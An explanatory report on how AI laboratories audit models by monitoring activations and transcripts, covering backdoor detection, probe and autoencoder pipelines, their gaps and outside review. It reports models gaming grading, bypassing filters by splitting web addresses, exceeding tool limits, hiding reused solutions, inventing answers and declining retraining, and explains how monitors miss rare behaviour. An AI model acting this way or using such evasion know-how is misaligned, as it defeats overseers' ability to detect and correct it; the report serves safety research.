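The way researchers plant a behaviour can make it unusually easy to find. WeightWatch flagged every response to one type of trigger when researchers planted the backdoor with LoRA, but only 56% when they used full fine-tuning. LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, and an SVD is good at finding changes of that form. Similarly, the misaligned Haiku model was trained on documents that named and explained its hidden motivation, which may have made the motivation easier for an NLA to describe. A motivation that emerged gradually during ordinary training might have no such description.

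Activation methods have also had a few successes with behaviours that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian answer, NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before the only plausible clue, the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers found the same early signs in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data.

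Zhong and Raghunathan had a similar success with OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. Unusually many of the texts with the most extreme scores were requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. They traced this pattern to a collection of shared chatbot conversations in the fine-tuning data. In both cases the training data independently confirmed the finding, so these are strong examples of activation methods detecting something real. They don't show how many other behaviours the same methods missed.

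Some natural properties have no record to check against. NLA descriptions sometimes suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when its written output doesn't mention this, but nobody can observe the model's belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in real use, and more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards a direction for being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the mentions. These results support using the frequency of mentions to compare conditions, but they don't give the true rate of suspicion. In one blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of suspicion in the model's written output, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each response.

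Planted behaviours tell an auditor more when they match the claim under test. If the claim is about behaviours that occur in one transcript in a million, the planted examples should be equally rare, and the people running the audit shouldn't know which transcripts contain them. If the audit finds all of 20 independently planted examples, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 14% of examples of that kind. If it misses most of them, finding no similar natural behaviour is very weak evidence that there is none.

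## How laboratories monitor activations in practice

Some laboratories already search activations for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search the company ran during post-training, the stage in which reinforcement learning and other methods turn a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic had never run its method on this scale. It took several shortcuts that an exhaustive audit would avoid, and dropped one of them for its next large model.

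### The Claude Mythos Preview pipeline

The search had six steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Choose latents for a list of concepts, including reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts to identify these latents, and researchers added others that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
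3. Periodically sample transcripts from post-training and record each latent's maximum activity in each one.
4. Flag a transcript if a maximum is in the top 1% by comparison with a calibration set.
5. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and discard clusters where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason. For example, the model might have been reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character.
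6. Filter the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour and read the worst ones by hand.

Anthropic gives three examples of what this found. In one, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A latent for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model decided that its tools weren't enough for a task in a web browser, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Latents for "security bypass" and for snooping were active.

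In the third case, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this. The solution was valid, so a reader of the text might have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic worries that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

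The names of latents can mislead, as another case from the same system card shows. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model then planned to leave the flag out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Latents related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text didn't mention them. But descriptions of the activations generated by a second tool presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

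### What the shortcuts can miss

An exhaustive audit would read every layer, because the model may represent some concepts only in layers before or after the one examined. The SAE was also trained on one snapshot of a model that was still in training, so its latents may have fitted later versions less well. An auditor could check for this by measuring the SAE's reconstruction error on each new version.

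The list of concepts leaves out anything the researchers didn't think of and anything without a latent of its own. An audit could examine every latent instead, but it would need a much stricter threshold. If an SAE has 131,000 latents and each flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 1,300 of them flag the average transcript, so the main benefit of the list is less work for reviewers rather than less compute.

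Sampling can miss rare behaviour completely, and a model might exploit this by misbehaving too rarely for a sample to catch. Anthropic tested whether its models could act rarely on request by asking them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. A model that followed the instruction would take the action about 40 times in 4,000 attempts. Mythos Preview never took it without help. It did so twice when the prompt included a random identifier, and 18 times when the prompt explained how to make a random choice. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covers a simple instruction and later models may be better at it.

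Recording only the maximum can hide weak activity that lasts throughout a transcript. An exhaustive audit could also record the average with almost no extra computation or storage.

The threshold fixes the share of ordinary transcripts that each latent flags, but not the share of real cases it catches. Suppose 2% of the calibration transcripts contain fiction about deceit, which raises the deception latent to about 10, while real deceit by the model raises it to only 6. The threshold for the top 1% is then about 10, so the pipeline misses every real case. An auditor could avoid this by excluding fiction from the calibration set, or by using known examples of the behaviour to set the threshold.

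Clustering can lead the auditor to discard a real case, such as deceit during a role-play, because it resembles the false alarms. Any audit of this size has to discard most of what it flags, but the auditor can estimate how many real cases the discards contain by reading a random sample of them.

These losses multiply. If the sample includes 10% of transcripts, and the threshold, the clustering and the final filter each keep 90% of the real cases that reach them, the pipeline finds about 7% of all real cases. Anthropic's description of the pipeline includes no sampling rate or estimate of missed cases. The examples are good evidence that the method can find real problems, but they don't show how many it missed.

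### Probes on every training transcript

Two months later, Anthropic stopped sampling for this kind of search. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the company ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. The probes covered dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested, among other things. As before, Claude clustered and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and researchers read the most concerning ones.

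For the chosen concepts, this is close to an exhaustive audit of the training transcripts. It also needs little extra computation. Reinforcement learning normally runs the model over each finished transcript to work out how to adjust the model's weights, so a laboratory can in principle apply probes to activations that training already produces.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the probes revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the probes' scores. Training on the scores could have shifted the concepts to other directions in the model's activations. Fixing the problems might still favour versions of the model that the probes don't flag, though this pressure is probably much weaker.

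Anthropic also had a Claude-based investigator examine the flagged transcripts, along with misaligned ones from other sources. The investigator mainly used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and looked for places where the NLA's descriptions of the activations conflicted with the model's stated reasoning.

One of the clearest findings came from a test in which the model's instructions forbade direct internet access. After a filter rejected its first request, the model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments, which hid the address from the filter. This appeared in NLA descriptions as a trick to bypass the filter. The command itself supports that reading, since there is little other reason to break up an address.

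The evidence is much weaker in a simulated session where the model declined to consent to retraining. Its reply was calm and ruled out sabotage, but the NLA descriptions included "weighing sabotage". The whole conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the NLA may have picked up the theme rather than an intention. Anthropic warns against treating such descriptions as the model's real position.

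An investigator looking for conflicts will probably find some in any large collection of transcripts when using a tool that sometimes invents details. Anthropic could measure how often this happens by giving the same investigator ordinary transcripts that no probe had flagged.

The probes sometimes flagged transcripts for unexpected reasons. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding session in which the model found the reference solution in the project's history, used it, and didn't mention this in its report. Another, for "instruction violation", flagged a transcript in which the model ended a search after one tool call, although the search was supposed to be exhaustive. NLA descriptions suggested concern about running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. Adding more probes takes few resources and may turn up problems like the first by chance, but an auditor can't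 rely on chance to support a claim that such problems are absent.

### Reviews that read only text

Anthropic's training review of its next model, Claude Sonnet 5, used the text of transcripts rather than activations. The model's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks later, says that the company sampled several tens of thousands of training transcripts and used other Claude models to summarise them in stages.

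It found a large increase in "glitchy" passages, such as a stray Chinese character in the middle of English reasoning. The model also invented information more often as training went on. For example, when a user asked for the total price of three water heaters as a number only, the model answered $8,400 even though it had no way to look up the prices. In other cases it repeatedly went over the same points without deciding.

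Open-ended reading can find problems that a list of concepts leaves out, such as stray Chinese characters, which few researchers would have thought to train a probe for. But it can't reveal reasoning that the model never writes down, and the sample was small. Even if the summaries had caught everything, finding no examples of a behaviour in 30,000 independent transcripts would only put an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on its rate.

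Anthropic did use activations to study a narrower question in Sonnet 5's assessment, and found evidence that the model's representations largely distinguish tests from real internal use. It reported fewer evaluations than for Mythos 5 because Sonnet 5 is less capable and so its risks are more predictable.

Anthropic again reports an automated audit of the model's behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring of internal use also caught rare cases of the model working around safety measures. These findings concern the model's behaviour rather than its activations.

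A mistake in another investigation shows how a partial search can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, then scanned about 141,000 of them and identified three incidents. The agent had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found this set, which contained a fourth incident, weeks later while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. A more accurate detector would not have caught the fourth incident, because the scan did not include those transcripts.

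The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts, found the same four incidents and identified no others as severe. The scan could miss a transcript in which the model had split a web address into fragments, as Mythos 5 did to get past the filter, unless the transcript contained another sign of internet access.

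Probing activations on the same scale would be expensive but possible. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens and came from a model like Kimi K2, running them all through the model at Goodfire's speed would cost about $1.5 million, and running only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost about $29,000.

| Review | What it examined | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, training | Latents at one layer | Periodic samples |
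| Mythos 5, training | Probe scores | Every transcript for most of post-training |
| Mythos 5, follow-up | NLA descriptions | Flagged transcripts and known cases of misalignment |
| Sonnet 5, training | Text | Several tens of thousands of transcripts |
| Security incidents, first scan | Text | About 481 million transcripts |
| Security incidents, second scan | Text | The 9.2 million that the first scan flagged |

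### Monitoring live traffic

Training transcripts don't include everything that real users ask a model to do. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. NLAs take too much compute to describe every token of live traffic, but linear probes can score every token with almost no extra compute, since the model already computes the activations to answer.

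False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a million, and a probe catches 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversations. In 100 million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 real cases and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct.

A 1% false alarm rate isn't unusually high. In one of Anthropic's tests of whether models can evade monitoring, the monitor wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless runs.

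A second, more expensive check can cut the flagged conversations to a number people can read. If it clears 99.9% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, 1,000 false alarms and 81 real cases remain, so about one in 13 of the remaining conversations is a real case. At 10,000 tokens per conversation, a model the size of Kimi K2 would cost about $3,000 to read the million flagged conversations at Goodfire's speed, not counting the cost of generating its replies.

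The two checks together miss 19% of the real cases in this example. A company can measure false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations, but measuring misses is harder because the company has to find real cases another way or plant artificial ones.

### Outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because the company's alignment assessments would probably have found it. If those assessments often miss such problems, finding nothing is only weak evidence for the claim.

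Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

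They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. This is a reason for caution about published case studies, which laboratories select themselves.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, so they didn't independently test how many cases any monitor misses. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change during the company's review.

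Anthropic has also acknowledged finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, though it didn't consider them a significant safety risk.

### Why activation monitors are not the main defence

Results from recent models support Lindsey's concern that text is becoming a weaker check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which the text may not show.

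Explaining models completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has progressed faster. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from seeking complete explanations to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

But Lindsey says that the new tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The results from Mythos 5 are consistent with this, because NLAs can invent details and probes cover only the concepts researchers chose. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

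Laboratories therefore need other protections that work even when a monitor misses something. Anthropic's August report lists several for internal use, including sandboxes that restrict what a model can access, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of proposed code changes.
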